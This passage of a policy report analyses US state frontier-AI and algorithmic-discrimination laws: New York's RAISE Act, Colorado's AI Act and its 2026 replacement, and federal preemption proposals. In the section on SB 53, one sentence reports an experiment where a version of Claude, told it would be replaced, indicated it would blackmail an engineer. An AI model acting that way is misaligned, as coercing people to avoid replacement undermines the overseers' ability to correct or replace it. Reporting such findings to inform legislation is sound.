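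Governor Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 after legislators agreed to change it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Pozza, Scott and White (2026) trace the amendments from their introduction in January to her signature on 27 March. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* describes the result as "narrower and less punitive".

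The amendments replaced the original article with one based on SB 53. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the final text, repeats California's definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident almost word for word and drops the original's broader treatment of near misses. New York kept a shorter reporting deadline, which gives a developer 72 hours from the time it determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has.

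| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | 10^26 operations and over $100 million in training costs | Over 10^26 operations and over $500 million in revenue | Same as SB 53 |
| Unreasonably dangerous models | Release prohibited | No prohibition | No prohibition |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Independent audits | Required | Not required | Not required |
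| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | Yes | No |
| Main state body | New Board of Frontier Models | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |

New York's supervision may prove stronger than California's. From 1 January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the new office's costs. The office will therefore have its own income, and Davis Wright Tremaine describes the department's rulemaking power as broad. The department already regulates banks and insurers and has enforced cybersecurity rules on them since 2017. New York is reusing an existing institution, as expected under the groundwork claim, but that institution grew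 out of financial regulation rather than rules for AI harms.

### Audits in Illinois and whistleblowers in Connecticut

Illinois legislators passed SB 315 in 2026, though it was not yet law at the start of July. The bill follows the California and New York model but adds a yearly independent audit from 2028. In 2025, Wiener dropped a similar requirement that would have started in 2030.

Connecticut adopted only one part of the model, protection for whistleblowers at frontier developers. Brennen notes that its legislators left out risk assessments, incident reports and audits. Connecticut also adopted chatbot rules, so it is the state that comes closest to fitting the crowding-out hypothesis. But California already required the same few companies to publish frameworks, so a similar requirement in Connecticut might have added little.

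In September 2026, California enacted two general laws on AI audits and auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. They address the shortage of auditors that had led legislators to delay SB 53's audits until 2030. Some auditors on California's register could also be available when Illinois needs them.

### What made passage possible

Most of the preparation for these laws came from earlier work on frontier safety. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection names SB 1047, the EU AI Act and the working group's report as sources for SB 53. None of these is an American harm-based law, although the EU Act began as a European law of that kind. New York then copied California. SB 1047 failed, but it gave legislators a text to cut down and companies a reason to accept something milder.

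The duties were also familiar to the companies. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers already published safety frameworks as standard practice. Anthropic supported the bill, writing to the committee that it would "formalize practices" that Anthropic and many others already followed, and contrasting it with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. Anthropic also worried that, without the bill, competition might tempt developers to cut back their safety programmes.

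The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology groups opposed SB 53 unless it was amended, arguing that duties should depend on a model's risk and not on its developer's size. They cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with a powerful model. They also considered a $1 million penalty excessive for what might be a paperwork error. If laws on present AI harms were crowding out laws on catastrophic risk, we would expect opponents to argue that the existing AI laws were sufficient. In the passages the committee quotes, these groups made that kind of argument only about whistleblowers, and they cited general employment law rather than AI law.

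Groups that work on present harms did help SB 53. Its registered supporters included Common Sense Media, Mothers Against Media Addiction and several other children's organisations, alongside labour unions and groups concerned with existential risk. The list shows that the children's groups did not treat frontier safety as a rival cause, though registering support takes little effort and doesn't indicate how hard any of them lobbied.

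Sponsors' careers give mixed evidence of a link between regulating present harms and regulating frontier safety. In California, Wiener had worked on frontier safety since SB 1047, while another senator, Steve Padilla, wrote the chatbot law. In New York, state senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored a 2024 law on addictive social media feeds, a present harm though not one caused by chatbots, before sponsoring the RAISE Act.

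The committee that considered SB 53 relied heavily on experiments. No single incident prompted the bill in the way that Sewell Setzer's death prompted chatbot legislation. In one experiment, MIT students used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. In another, a version of Anthropic's Claude, when told it would be replaced, indicated that it would blackmail an engineer. Legislators can evidently act on laboratory evidence, at least when the law costs companies little.

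Legislators' official explanations don't address whether the chatbot bill helped SB 53 or competed with it. In his statement to the committee, Wiener presented SB 53 as proof that safety "does not stifle success" and did not mention chatbots. The law's findings cite the experts' report and testimony at legislative hearings. If worry about chatbots won votes for SB 53, Wiener had little reason not to mention it, but official statements rarely record why members vote as they do.

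China may offer a better example of how regulating present harms can lay the groundwork for governing catastrophic risks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) notes that Chinese regulators already require assessments before release, mainly for content and security, and argues that these could be extended to catastrophic risks. In California, SB 243 created no such assessment for SB 53 to build on.

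### Whether transparency was all that remained

A sceptic could accept all of this and still believe in crowding-out. They could argue that California and New York passed frontier laws only after removing the duties that would have forced a company to change its behaviour. Publishing a safety plan is much easier than accepting an audit or holding back a dangerous model. The passage of SB 53 therefore does not show that harm-based laws had no effect on it.

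The sceptic is right about how much was lost, but the record suggests other causes. Industry opposition explains many of the cuts to SB 53, and Hochul said she was concerned about vague wording. Newsom treated chatbot rules similarly, signing SB 243 but vetoing the stricter AB 1064. If chatbot rules had taken political support away from frontier safety, we would expect the stricter chatbot bill to have done better. A simpler explanation is that Newsom was reluctant to burden AI companies with either kind of rule.

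The events of 2026 fit the sceptic's case better. California's second chatbot law, SB 1119, requires independent audits, while SB 53 still requires none, even of a developer whose model could help someone build a weapon. Within a year, the rules for a present harm have become stricter on audits than the frontier rules. Chatbot regulation may have crowded out stronger frontier rules, or the difference may simply reflect greater public demand to protect children, which would have existed without any chatbot law.

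Some legislators are treating transparency as a first step. Gounardes has introduced a bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law*, that would direct the new office to set minimum standards for frontier frameworks by July 2028. The existing laws also provide for review. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change which models and developers SB 53 covers, but its mandate does not cover those developers' obligations. New York's office will report annually from 2028 and can recommend changes to any part of the RAISE Act.

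## Colorado's AI Act: the cost objection and the law's retreat

Colorado passed a broad AI law more than a year before California enacted SB 53, then replaced it before any company had to comply. The law addressed discrimination by software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. It covered the employers and lenders that use such software as well as the companies that sell it, which gave many more businesses a reason to object than a law on frontier models would. If expensive rules on present harms provoke a backlash that spreads to frontier rules, it is likely to appear in Colorado.

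### What the law required of a small employer

According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), legislators introduced the bill, SB 24-205, on 10 April 2024 and passed it four weeks later, on 8 May, by 41 votes to 22 in the House. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 17 May.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined a *consequential decision* as one with a material legal or similarly significant effect on whether, or on what terms, a Colorado resident gets education, work, credit, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. An AI system was "high-risk" if it made such a decision or was a substantial factor in one, meaning its output helped someone decide and could change the result. The law aimed to prevent *algorithmic discrimination*, defined as unlawful differential treatment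 or impact based on characteristics such as race, age, sex or disability.

Suppose a Denver plumbing company with 40 employees buys a program that ranks job applicants. The program is high-risk because its rankings can change who gets an interview. The vendor is the *developer* and the plumbing company is the *deployer*. Both would have had to use reasonable care to protect applicants from discrimination they knew about or could reasonably foresee.

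The vendor would also have had to tell the plumbing company what kind of data it had used to train the program, how it had tested for discrimination and how a person should monitor the results. It would have had to publish a summary on its website of its high-risk systems and how it managed their risks. If it found that the program had probably discriminated against applicants, it would have had 90 days to tell the state attorney general and its customers.

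The plumbing company itself had to tell applicants about the program and its purpose before making a decision. An applicant it rejected could learn the main reasons for the decision, how much the program had contributed and where the data came from. The applicant could then correct wrong data and, if technically feasible, appeal to a human reviewer.

With 40 employees, the company would probably have avoided the heaviest duties. The law did not require deployers with fewer than 50 full-time staff to have a risk-management programme, complete a yearly impact assessment or publish a statement about their systems. This exemption applied only if they did not train the system on their own data, kept to the uses the vendor had disclosed, and showed consumers any comparable assessment the vendor had supplied. A company with 60 employees would have had all three duties. Its impact assessment would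 have described the system's purpose, data and performance, analysed the risk of discrimination, and explained what the company was doing to reduce that risk.

### Two years of revision

Polis wanted changes from the start. Rice (2026), in *SB 189*, a comparison of the two laws for the Future of Privacy Forum, notes that Polis worried about innovation when he signed the bill. In a public letter that June, the bill's main sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, committed to revising it.

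Rodriguez's first attempt failed. His 2025 bill would have broadened an exemption for smaller deployers, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *SB25-318* (2025). But Bryan Leach, chief executive of the Denver technology company Ibotta, told The Colorado Sun (2025) that it "substantially heightens the costs and administrative burdens on small businesses". A rival bill would have exempted businesses with fewer than 250 employees or less than $5 million in revenue. In a special session that August, legislators agreed only to delay the law's start from 1 February to 30 June 2026, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026).

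Polis then convened a working group, which proposed replacing most of the law. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, sued Colorado on 9 April 2026, before legislators had acted on the proposals. The US Justice Department joined the suit on 24 April. Three days later, a magistrate judge approved an agreement that the state would not enforce the law for the time being.

Rodriguez introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, on 1 May. According to FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), it passed the Senate on 7 May and the House on 9 May, and Polis signed it on 14 May. The lawsuit probably made legislators more eager to act before June, but it cannot be the only reason for the retreat, because the governor had been asking for revisions for two years.

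The table shows what an employer using the ranking program must do under each version of the law. The last column is based on the signed text of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026).

| Employer's duty | 2024 law, under 50 staff | 2024 law, 50 staff or more | 2026 replacement, any size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Yes | Yes | No |
| Risk-management programme | No | Yes | No |
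| Yearly impact assessment | No | Yes | No |
| Public statement about its systems | No | Yes | No |
| Report discrimination to the attorney general | Yes | Yes | No |
| Notice before the decision | Yes | Yes | Yes, and a prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation after a rejection | Main reasons and the system's contribution | Same | Plain description of the decision and the system's role, within 30 days |
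| Chance to correct personal data | Yes | Yes | Yes, on request |
| Human review | If technically feasible | Same | If commercially reasonable |

Vendors no longer have a duty of care, and they no longer have to publish a statement or send reports to the attorney general. They must still tell customers about a program's intended uses, training data and known limits. The replacement also drops legal services from the list of covered decisions, but it covers personalised pricing more explicitly than the 2024 law did.

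The new law does not cover general-purpose chatbots if nobody markets them for consequential decisions and their terms of use forbid that use. Whether the rules apply depends largely on how a developer describes its product, as it would have under the exemption that EU governments proposed in 2022.

### What compliance would have cost

Much of the argument about cost concerned small businesses, but the law had already exempted many of them from its most expensive duties. Mondaq (2026) lists risk-management programmes and annual impact assessments among the old law's most burdensome requirements. The 40-person plumbing company would have had to do neither. Its main costs would have been notices, explanations and time spent on appeals, and the replacement law keeps a version of each. Most of the savings therefore go to vendors and larger employers.

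Leach gave no figure for the burden in the email that the *Sun* quotes. The European Commission's estimate for the EU AI Act is a poor guide to an American employer's costs, because most of the duties in that law fall on the company that supplies the system.

A closer estimate comes from California, where the state's privacy agency in 2024 put the first-year cost of proposed rules on automated decisions, risk assessments and cybersecurity audits at about $3.5 billion. After narrowing the rules in 2025, the agency cut its estimate to about $1.2 billion. Both figures are forecasts, and because they include cybersecurity audits, it is hard to infer what an impact assessment for one hiring program would cost. But the drop shows how much the total depends on which companies and tools the rules cover. Colorado's first law was broad, covering any tool whose output could change a decision.

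The 2024 law also had provisions to limit the expense. A company could write one assessment for several similar systems, or reuse one completed under another law, and its risk programme had to be reasonable for its size. The burden would probably have been heaviest for companies just above the 50-employee limit, which would have faced the full set of duties without a large company's legal staff.

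Consumer and civil-liberties advocates worried more about loopholes than about cost. In *Politico Magazine* in April 2024, Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports and Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology argued that state bills on automated decisions would let companies decide that the rules did not apply to them. They had some evidence from New York City, which requires employers to publish bias audits of certain hiring tools. Researchers who checked 391 employers found audits from only 18. Some of the others may not have used such tools, but outsiders could not tell. A law with this weakness costs businesses little, partly because many never apply it.

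Advocates also have a good reason to value impact assessments. A rejected applicant can learn from a notice that a program ranked her, but she cannot see how it ranked everyone else. Discrimination by such programs often shows up only when hundreds of applicants are compared, and the vendor and employer have the data to do that. Colorado removed the requirement for impact assessments, which were the most likely to reveal this discrimination, and kept the duties that depend on individuals noticing it.

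### Legal uncertainty and objections to the law's aim

Even a business that could afford an impact assessment might have feared the 2024 law because it could not tell what "reasonable care" required. The law let the attorney general write clarifying rules but did not require him to. xAI claimed in its lawsuit that key provisions were unconstitutionally vague, according to Jenner & Block. Repeated attempts to revise the law added to the uncertainty, since a company that prepared early might have been preparing for requirements that would change.

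The replacement law requires the attorney general to adopt rules by 1 January 2027. Until 2030, it also usually gives companies 60 days to correct a violation before he can sue. But as Rice notes, it removes a defence for companies that fix their mistakes and follow a recognised risk framework, and it no longer presumes that a company complying with the law has used reasonable care. Losing that presumption matters less because the duty of care has gone too. In discrimination cases under existing law, courts must divide fault between vendor and employer, and neither can generally use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination to the other.

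The lawsuit also makes enforcement uncertain for now. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026), the April agreement covers any replacement law passed in the same session. xAI has 28 days after the state finishes its rules to ask the court to block the law. The attorney general may not act on any violation that occurs earlier than two weeks after the court rules on that request. Because only the attorney general can enforce the replacement, it could take effect in January 2027 with nobody able to enforce it.

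The federal government objected to the law's purpose, so a cheaper or clearer law with the same purpose would have met the same objection. The Justice Department (2026) argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintended disparities by race and sex while exempting some efforts to increase diversity. One official described this as forcing companies to "infect their products with woke DEI ideology" (DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion). xAI argued that the law would make developers give up objective truth-seeking in favour of the state's views.

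Part of the federal argument has some force, because an employer that finds a racial gap in its rankings may not know whether the gap is unlawful, and may adjust the results by race to be safe. But SB 24-205 covered only *unlawful* treatment or impact, and employers already faced discrimination claims over practices with unequal effects. The law's diversity exemption applied to widening a pool of applicants or customers, and did not mention choosing among them. By mid-November 2026 the court had not ruled on any of these arguments.

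These objections call for different remedies. Legislators could help small firms with a larger exemption and reduce uncertainty with clearer rules, but they could satisfy the Justice Department only by dropping the duty to prevent unintended disparities. Colorado did drop it, but Polis's working group was looking for lighter duties on business, so this does not prove that the federal objection was the reason.

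### Broad discrimination laws fail while narrower rules spread

Other states also retreated from Colorado's approach. Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, vetoed a similar bill in March 2025, saying it would hold back job creation and investment. Texas legislators began with a bill like Colorado's but passed a law that prohibits developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate. Unequal results alone do not prove a violation of the Texas law.

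Brennen, who directs the NYU Center on Technology Policy, describes a "near total collapse of broad algorithmic discrimination protection" in 2026. But in the same months, states led by both parties passed narrower consumer laws. States enacted at least six laws restricting health insurers' use of AI, including in Republican-led Iowa and Democratic-led Washington. Connecticut and Nebraska limited or regulated the use of AI to vary prices.

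A law on insurers mainly provokes insurers, whereas Colorado's law gave employers, lenders, landlords, hospitals and software companies a shared reason to object. People can also picture a patient denied treatment by her insurer's software more easily than a statistical disparity among job applicants. The companion-chatbot laws likewise affected one industry and addressed harms that were easy to picture. Legislators were still interested in present harms in 2026 but preferred to regulate them one industry at a time.

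### What the retreat means for frontier rules

The law that Colorado weakened had no provisions on frontier AI. It defined risk only as discrimination and exempted research and testing before release. Replacing it therefore reduced protection against a present harm but not against catastrophe.

California and New York enacted frontier AI laws in 2025, while Colorado was still arguing about its own law, and Illinois legislators passed a frontier bill in 2026. This suggests that hostility to expensive AI rules does not spread easily from one kind to another. As in the EU, lawmakers retreated from rules that affected thousands of ordinary businesses but kept those for a few large developers.

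Colorado still has no frontier AI law. Its legislators reopened the 2024 law in two regular sessions and a special one, which may have left them less time or patience for other AI bills. A 2025 bill, HB 25-1212, would have protected AI developers' employees who reported risks to public safety, but it did not pass. It might equally have failed if legislators had never taken up algorithmic discrimination.

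Colorado offers little support for the groundwork claim either. The duties it removed, such as risk programmes, assessments and reports to the attorney general, were the ones most like those in frontier laws. Because the old law never took effect, neither companies nor officials gained practice with them. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 in the first year to enforce the new law and assumed the work would take 0.4 of a full-time employee.

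The 2024 law may have done more damage to frontier rules outside Colorado. President Trump's December 2025 executive order against state AI laws singled it out as an example of what was wrong with them. A federal ban on such laws broad enough to remove Colorado's could also have removed SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

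## Federal preemption: which state AI rules were to be struck down and which spared

The first federal attempt to *preempt* state AI laws, or override them with federal law, treated discrimination laws, chatbot laws and frontier laws alike. A clause in the House's 2025 budget bill would have barred states for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems (quoted in Hung 2026). The clause would probably have made Colorado's law, New York's first chatbot law and any later frontier law unenforceable.

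State lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans opposed the clause, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Three months later Newsom signed SB 53, which California could not have enforced under the ban. Campaigners on present harms, such as Megan Garcia, therefore helped keep frontier laws possible, as the groundwork claim predicts, but the vote was too lopsided to show which objection mattered most.

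### The executive order of December 2025

President Trump kept pressing for preemption, declaring in November 2025 that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Jung, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, 2026). An attempt to put preemption into the annual defence bill failed (SiliconANGLE, *White House releases AI policy framework focused on state regulations, power generation*, 2026). On 11 December Trump signed Executive Order 14365.

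An executive order cannot repeal state laws, so Trump told federal agencies to challenge them in other ways. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), lists three complaints: that fifty different sets of rules burden companies, especially start-ups; that some states make companies build "ideological bias" into their models; and that some state laws reach beyond the state's borders. The only state law it singles out is Colorado's, as an example of the second complaint.

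The order then gives agencies these instructions:

- The Attorney General must set up a task force to sue states whose AI laws conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy.
- The Commerce Department must list onerous state laws. The list must include any that make models alter truthful outputs, and any that may force developers or deployers to disclose or report information unconstitutionally.
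- Commerce must withhold some federal broadband money from states on the list, and other agencies must consider similar conditions on their grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission must consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.
- The FTC must explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require altered outputs.

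Of the tasks the order assigns, only the FTC's is limited to the complaint about Colorado. The instructions on disclosure and reporting cover most of what SB 53 and the RAISE Act require. The order therefore also threatened frontier laws, although its only example is a discrimination law. We would expect this if a backlash against harm-based rules spread to frontier rules. But Colorado's law required disclosures too, and the complaint about fifty sets of state rules would apply to frontier laws even if Colorado had never regulated AI.

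The order also required Trump's advisers to draft a preemption law for Congress. The draft could not propose overriding lawful state rules on child safety, data-centre infrastructure or the state's own use of AI. Frontier safety is not on this list of exemptions, though the advisers could add other topics. The exemptions limit only the draft law, and nothing in the order would stop the task force from suing over a state chatbot law.

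### Utah's bill on frontier models and children

Two months later, the White House opposed Utah's HB 286, which contained both kinds of rule. Doug Fiefia, a Republican member of the state House and a former Google sales manager, wrote the bill for developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), those with annual revenue of at least $500 million would have had to publish a safety plan, and also a child protection plan if they ran a chatbot with a million monthly users that minors could foreseeably reach. The bill also required incident reports to a state office within 15 days and gave whistleblowers a right to sue.

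A House committee approved HB 286 without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill, including its child protection plan, died in the Senate. Adding child protection had evidently not been enough to save the frontier duties.

HB 286 also supports a rival explanation, that some opponents object to frontier rules themselves. None of the bill's main duties concerned discrimination, so the complaint about ideological bias does not explain the administration's hostility to it. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) judged in July that the White House had mainly been trying to preempt state laws on AI safety. A backlash against discrimination laws also cannot explain why eight members of Congress opposed SB 1047 in 2024, because they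 wanted more attention to discrimination.

White House pressure may also help explain why Republican-led states have passed chatbot laws but no frontier laws. The evidence is limited to one letter to one state, and the quoted passages do not specify which duties made the bill unfixable. Republican voters did not punish Fiefia for the bill. In June he defeated a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5 to 30.5 per cent.

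### Congress separates development from use

On 20 March 2026 the White House published the legislative framework that Trump had ordered. *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, 2026) describes it as a set of nonbinding recommendations that prioritize child safety, among other aims, and call for "targeted" preemption. The White House asked Congress to override state laws that "impose undue burdens" (quoted in Law360, *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws*, 2026). According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the White House particularly wanted to preempt state regulation of AI development. Frontier laws mainly regulate development, while chatbot laws mainly regulate use.

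Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, used the same distinction in their Great American AI Act. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that they released the 269-page draft on 4 June. The draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. eWeek notes that states would have kept generally applicable laws, common-law claims and rules on how companies deploy or offer AI. Chatbot laws, Colorado's duties on employers and lawsuits like Garcia's would therefore mostly have survived.

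Commentators disagreed about whether the bill would preempt state laws on frontier developers. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the bill's wording could preempt all three. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the bill would leave such laws alone, though it would displace a California law on training data. Both readings are plausible, because a law like SB 53 regulates both how a company tests a model during development and what it publishes at release.

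In exchange for preemption, the draft included federal transparency and incident-reporting duties similar to California's and New York's, along with a system of outside auditors. LawAI considered it the best federal proposal on frontier AI so far, but thought preemption made it harmful overall.

Opponents included people concerned with both kinds of rule. On 16 June, 203 state legislators from 42 states sent Congress a letter asking it to remove the preemption clause. They were 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). The letter, which Fiefia signed, warned that technology companies would "almost certainly weaponize" the clause in court. Exempting rules on use had not won over campaigners who cared mainly about present harms. Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, told the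 *Washington Examiner* that the draft traded away child-safety, civil-rights and consumer laws "for nothing in return".

### The FTC's argument against Colorado

On 1 July the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on the policy statement that Trump had ordered. According to the agency's press release (FTC, 2026), a company that secretly steers its model's answers towards an ideological goal may break the federal ban on deceptive business practices, because customers may expect accurate answers. The FTC argued that Colorado's law appeared to push companies into doing this and was therefore "impliedly preempted" where it conflicted with federal regulation.

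By then Colorado had replaced the law. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) calls the act in Trump's order "since-revised", while PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) reports that the FTC was targeting the revised version. If so, the argument is weak, because the notices, explanations and human reviews that remain in the law do not obviously make a model less accurate.

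The digital-rights group EFF (2026) objected that the FTC cannot preempt state AI laws that Congress has left in place, and that the statement would make the agency a judge of which AI outputs are accurate enough. A policy statement only explains how an agency reads the law, so a court would still have to decide whether the theory is right. Even if a court accepted it, the federal objection to a discrimination law would probably not extend to the frontier laws SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because neither tells a developer to change a model's answers.

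### The FRONTIER Act would bar the frontier rules and spare the others

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. Four other House members, from both parties, are listed as sponsors in LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Section 9(b) of the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

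- disclosure of how they assess and manage catastrophic risk
- outside audits and verification of that work
- reports of safety and security incidents to government

The section has no expiry date. It would still let states protect minors from harm by AI systems, regulate businesses that use AI, enforce general laws that do not single out developers, and set rules for their own purchases. In its *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), Rep. Lori Trahan's office named SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the laws it had in mind.

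The bill would therefore leave Colorado's rules for employers in place but strike down state frontier laws that the President's order had not mentioned. If anger at Colorado had motivated the bill, we would expect it to strike down Colorado's rules and spare the frontier laws. The sponsors wanted the federal government to regulate catastrophic risk instead of the states, and they proposed much stricter duties than any of the three states had adopted.

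Under the bill, a new Under Secretary of Commerce would set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, something SB 53 does not do. Large developers would need a yearly independent audit and would have to report a theft of model weights even if nobody was hurt. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend its development or use, at first for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of 90 days. A company that defied the order could face penalties of $10 million a day.

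This would be a good exchange for frontier safety if Congress passed the bill and officials enforced it well, but it leaves gaps that states could not fill. The federal duties apply only to developers that have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model, and the Under Secretary could raise that threshold but not lower it. The ban on state rules applies to AI developers of any size. A developer whose largest training run used 5 × 10^25 operations would have no federal safety duties, and no state could require it to publish a safety plan, however dangerous its models were.

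States might lose their powers months before the main federal duties began. Large developers would have at least a year to publish their frameworks, but Section 9 does not delay the bar on state rules.

The three areas do not exactly match the line between present harms and catastrophic risks. The clause on incident reports covers "safety or security incidents" in general. If a state responded to the death of an adult such as Jonathan Gavalas by making developers report similar cases, the bill might block that rule, although it would allow the same rule for minors. Read literally, the bill would also let a state require a means of shutting a model down, as SB 1047 did, because that is not disclosure, an audit or an incident report, but the state could not require an outsider to check that the shutdown worked.

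### The case for one national standard

Obernolte's office defended the bar as a way to prevent a patchwork of state rules on catastrophic risk. A released pathogen would not stop at Utah's border, and the federal government has intelligence agencies and weapons laboratories that no state can match. Even Fiefia accepts part of this argument. At a 1 December panel reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), he said states should keep control of children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, while the federal government handles catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

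The complaint about conflicting rules is less convincing for frontier laws. New York copied most of SB 53, so the largest developers already face similar duties in both states. As an example of conflicting rules, Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, told the panel that some states require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they need to do it. That conflict is real, but it comes from child-safety laws, which most of the federal proposals would leave in place.

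In November 2025, CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue, which Wagener expects because businesses would adopt AI faster and become more productive. These assumptions are CCIA's own, and no independent estimate supports them.

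The estimate depends almost entirely on how much state laws slow adoption. If the effect on tax revenue were half as large, the total would fall to about $320 billion. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, and frontier laws affect so few companies that most of the supposed saving would have to come from preempting harm-based rules, many of which the FRONTIER Act would spare.

### A voluntary accord in September

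While the FRONTIER Act was in committee, the administration turned to voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee responsible for oversight.

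The accord has no legal force and displaces no state law. But it overlaps with the state rules that the FRONTIER Act would bar, especially on audits, and companies could cite it as a reason not to legislate on the subject. Seven months earlier, the White House had called Utah's bill unfixable. It may have objected more to binding state rules than to safety measures themselves, although the AI security incidents of that summer may also have changed its position.

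### A ceiling or a floor for stricter audits

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from adding to the federal duties in the three areas. On 19 November Trahan published a new outline with *floor preemption*, which displaces weaker state laws and leaves more protective ones in force. It would also require more incident reports, and add disclosure and audits where AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. She has not released the full text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

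The difference between a federal floor and a federal ceiling matters most to a state that wants stricter audits. Suppose a developer has earned $1 billion and spent $2 billion on AI over three years. Under the July bill, an auditor would check each year whether the company was following its own safety framework. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework was good enough. Illinois could require that second check for the smaller developer under a federal floor, but not under a ceiling.

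The table compares four proposals. The first column uses the clause Hung quotes, and the last column assumes that Trahan keeps the July bill's exemptions.

| State rule | 2025 moratorium | June 2026 draft | July 2026 bill | November 2026 outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child-safety rules for chatbots | Blocked | Mostly allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Discrimination rules for employers that use AI | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
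| Published safety plans for frontier models | Blocked | Disputed | Blocked | Allowed if more protective |
| Stricter audits of frontier developers | Blocked | Disputed | Blocked | Allowed |

A floor is hard to apply because someone must decide which law is more protective. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises this question about Trahan's outline. A state might require tougher audits than federal law but give companies longer to report incidents. If a court compared the laws one duty at a time, it would uphold the state's audit rule and strike down its reporting deadline. If it compared them as a whole, it could find either law more protective. Companies would also still face different rules in different states, which is what CCIA wants to end.

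### After the November elections

The midterm elections made Congress more likely to set minimum AI standards that states could exceed than to bar stricter state rules. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Because the question combined the two subjects, the poll did not measure how many voters were thinking about catastrophic risk, or even about chatbots. Democratic leaders had not decided whether to create a special committee on AI, and some incoming committee heads opposed one because it would take away part of their jurisdiction.

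Democrats still cannot pass a floor on their own if Trump objects, because they would need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate and two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. A floor would let states keep their strictest laws, which is hard to reconcile with Trump's demand for a single minimally burdensome standard. Trahan may therefore still need Republican support after weakening the part of the bill that attracted Republicans.

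State legislatures may act first. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more states. Only Democratic legislatures had passed frontier AI laws by July, so more states are now likely candidates to pass one.

At the December panel, neither Fiefia nor Alan Butler, who heads the privacy group EPIC, expected Congress to pass a comprehensive AI law within a year. Schruers expected some federal action but questioned how comprehensive it would be. Butler wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections. Fiefia plans to bring his bill back in 2027, this time as a state senator, and Utah lawmakers are considering whether to make audits mandatory.

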